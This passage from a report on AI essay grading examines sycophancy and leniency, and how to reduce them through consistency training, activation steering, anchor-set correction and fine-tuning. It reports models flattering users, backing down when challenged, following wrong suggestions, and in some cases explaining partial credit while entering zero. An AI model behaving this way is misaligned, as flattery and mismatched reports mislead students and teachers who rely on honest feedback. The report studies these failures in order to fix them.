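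Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore things it should notice. In Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, four versions of the method made two small models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. But correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the drop for correct suggestions was 1.10–1.32 times the drop for wrong ones. The training makes this likely, because a model can always give the same answer with and without a suggestion by ignoring the suggestion. Making the training target depend on whether the suggestion was right mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of suggestion.

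This matters less for essays than for facts, since knowing that a student wrote an essay doesn't help a model judge how good it is. But a student may also mention that she is twelve, that this is a first draft, or that the second paragraph is satire. A model that ignored all of these details might be a worse tutor, even if it graded more fairly.

The order of the prompt also matters. Gupta, Zhang and Jin put the suggestion before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt in testing, the two methods that match internal activity reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. Students often paste an essay and then say they worked hard on it, so a developer would need to vary the position of such remarks during training.

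No version of this training can correct leniency that doesn't depend on the author. If the model's comment on an anonymous essay is too lenient, training makes the model equally lenient in every other conversation. For example, it would not have corrected GPT-5's generous reviews of scientific papers.

### Adjusting the model's internal activity

Developers can also intervene while a model is answering, without retraining it. In their comparison of base and instruct models, Gupta and colleagues recorded the internal activity of five instruct models when a misleading cue changed a right answer and when it didn't. They averaged the activity for each case, and the difference between the averages gave a direction associated with giving in to the cue. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction from each model's activity as it answered new questions.

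Subtracting this direction corrected 7–20% of the answers that cues had made wrong, while subtracting a random direction of the same size corrected less than 5%. Gupta and colleagues chose the strength for each model so that at least 90% of the answers that had been right despite the cue stayed right. The method worked better when the cue was a user's suggested answer than when it was worked examples with wrong answers.

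The adjustment's side effects can outweigh a gain of this size. For Mistral 7B, it repaired 13.2% of the answers that cues had spoiled and damaged 9.6% of the sound ones. It would therefore raise the total number of right answers only if cues had spoiled more than about 42% of the answers. On questions without a cue, the five models kept 94–98% of their correct answers after the adjustment.

All the answers were single letters, and the effect may not last over a long comment. In a pilot with written-out reasoning, Gupta and colleagues found a much weaker direction that had little in common with the original. Papadatos and Freedman also describe an experiment by Rimsky and colleagues in which both subtracting and adding a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy. This remedy is still a proof of concept for essay feedback.

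### Correcting marks afterwards

A teacher who knows that a model marks too low can leave the model alone and correct its marks. She has it mark an anchor set, then calculates

corrected mark = model's mark − (model's average on the anchors − trusted average on the anchors)

Sunkavalli tested this and two more complex corrections on the Brazilian essays, using some essays as anchors and others to measure the remaining error. The errors below are root mean square errors, which count large mistakes more heavily than small ones, averaged over the models.

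| Correction | Error, points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant, from 10 anchor essays | 167 |
| Constant, from 30 | 162 |
| Constant, from 100 | 160 |
| Straight line, from 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution, from 100 | 178 |

Ten essays are enough to get most of the improvement that a constant can give. The straight line can also stretch marks that a model has compressed, but with this many anchors Sunkavalli can't tell whether it is better than a constant. The last method is the closest of the three to a forced distribution, because it gives the model's marks the same distribution as the trusted ones. It did worst because 100 essays are too few to estimate a whole distribution well.

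Even the best correction leaves an error of more than 150 points, because models disagree with people about individual essays as well as about the general level. The two parts combine as

error² = (average difference)² + (remaining disagreement)²

Nova Lite had an error of 216 points and marked 148 points too low on average. Adding 148 points to every mark would correct the average but leave an error of √(216² − 148²), or about 157 points. Having the model mark each essay several times doesn't reduce that remaining error much, since it mostly repeats the same judgement.

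The correction also changes who is harmed by grading errors. With 100 anchors, the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, because raising every mark also lifted weak essays above the pass mark. The total error rate fell from 57% to 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to decide alone who passes, even after correction.

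Anchors also help detect changes between versions of a model. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays would have given at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five changes that Sunkavalli studied. Detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100 essays. Correcting each version with its own anchors removed the false 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, usually leaving an error of no more than 13 points.

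A developer can use trusted marks in training as well. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 answers from their two computing exams. All five had been significantly worse than a single human grader, but after fine-tuning they were at least as good on both exams. Training on one exam also improved marking on the other, so the models had learned something more general than one mark scheme. This comes close to teaching a model the marking standard directly, instead of training it on which marks people prefer.

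Those marks came from double marking, which averages out some individual mistakes and shows where the standard is unclear. On the vision exam, the average difference between the two graders in a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks out of 35. Double marking can't reveal leniency that both graders share.

Anchor correction works only on numbers, so a student can't use it to adjust a comment such as "a thoughtful piece with a clear argument". Developers could fine-tune a model on comments that trusted markers wrote for essays of known quality, but neither Sunkavalli nor Habibullah and colleagues tested that.

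### What companies report

OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025 than the GPT-4o update, and the *GPT-5 system card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. But OpenAI has not clearly stopped training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company defending user feedback as often useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". With essay feedback, a thumbs-down may mean only that the student disliked an accurate comment. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* criticises OpenAI for never promising to stop using these ratings as a reward and keep them for assessment only.

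For a 2026 report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. One of its criteria was whether Claude gave "praise proportional to the merit of ideas". The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The figures combine excessive praise with backing down when challenged, so they don't show how often Claude praised too much. As in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, sycophancy was worst on questions with no agreed correct answer.

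A company that makes its model more candid may lose users. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* notes that many people asked OpenAI to bring back the earlier model after it released GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. Newgas also thinks OpenAI mishandled the launch, leaving users with lower limits and less capable models, so the complaints don't show how many people missed the flattery.

### Overcorrecting into harshness

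Marking too harshly can make a model useless as easily as marking too kindly can. Habibullah and colleagues traced the collapse of their open models under a harsh prompt to two sentences that restricted credit. One of them, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly," was enough on its own to make two of the three models they examined give almost everyone zero. The word "harsh" mattered much less. When they replaced it with "fair" but kept both sentences, Mistral Small's marks were still wrong by an average of 25 points out of 35. Some models listed partial credit in their written explanations but then entered a score of zero.

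Prompts for leniency are just as unpredictable. An instruction to mark leniently reduced GPT-5.4's average error on the vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69 marks, because the model had been too severe. On the machine-learning exam, the same instruction raised its error from 4.30 to 8.30. Nobody can predict whether a general instruction to be tougher or kinder will help without knowing whether the model marks that task too harshly or too generously.

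Penalties in training carry the same risk, since a large enough penalty on praise would teach a model to withhold it from excellent work. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty with a threshold to prevent this:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Here similarity measures how closely the reply's emotional tone matches the user's. The penalty is zero below 0.3, so a colder reply would not reduce it further. The two numbers are theoretical starting points. The threshold is sensible, but emotional similarity is the wrong target for essay feedback. If a student's request for comments had a flat tone and the model gushed, the tones might differ enough to avoid the penalty.

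Testing for harshness requires good essays as well as bad ones. A developer who measures only how often a model overpraises weak work will favour a model that never praises anything. An anchor set of essays with marks from 40 to 80 would reveal this harshness, because the model's comments on the best essay would be as discouraging as those on the worst.

### Which institutional rules have counterparts

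Rules that fix a standard carry over to models better than rules that make high marks scarce. An anchor set works even better with a model than with a person, because the model can mark the same hundred essays every week without remembering them. A quota requires a group of students' work to be marked together, and most chatbot users don't submit work that way. Because a chatbot has no job to lose, rules that protect raters from the people they judge carry over only to the people or models whose preferences train it.

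| Institutional rule | Nearest counterpart for a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forced distribution of marks | Limiting top marks when a model grades a batch of essays | A single conversation has no class to rank, and a strong batch loses marks it deserves |
| Cap on the average grade | A penalty that stops lenient comments from becoming more common | A college can calculate an average from its records, but a penalty needs a detector of undeserved praise |
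| Publishing course averages | Publishing each model's average leniency on the same essays | Users may choose the kindest model, as Cornell's students chose lenient courses |
| Calibration meetings | Comparing several models' marks for the same essay | Models that share a bias will agree with one another |
| Outside examiners | Independent raters, or a separate model that marks the essay without knowing who wrote it | Independent raters may not know what the essay deserves, and models can be lenient to absent authors |
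| Double marking | Two people marking each essay in the training data or anchor set | It shows where the markers disagree but not where both are lenient |
| Re-marking old scripts | Having each new version of a model mark the same anchor set | It corrects marks but not comments |
| Keeping student ratings out of promotion decisions | Keeping users' ratings out of the reward | The company may still choose which model to release by how much users like it |
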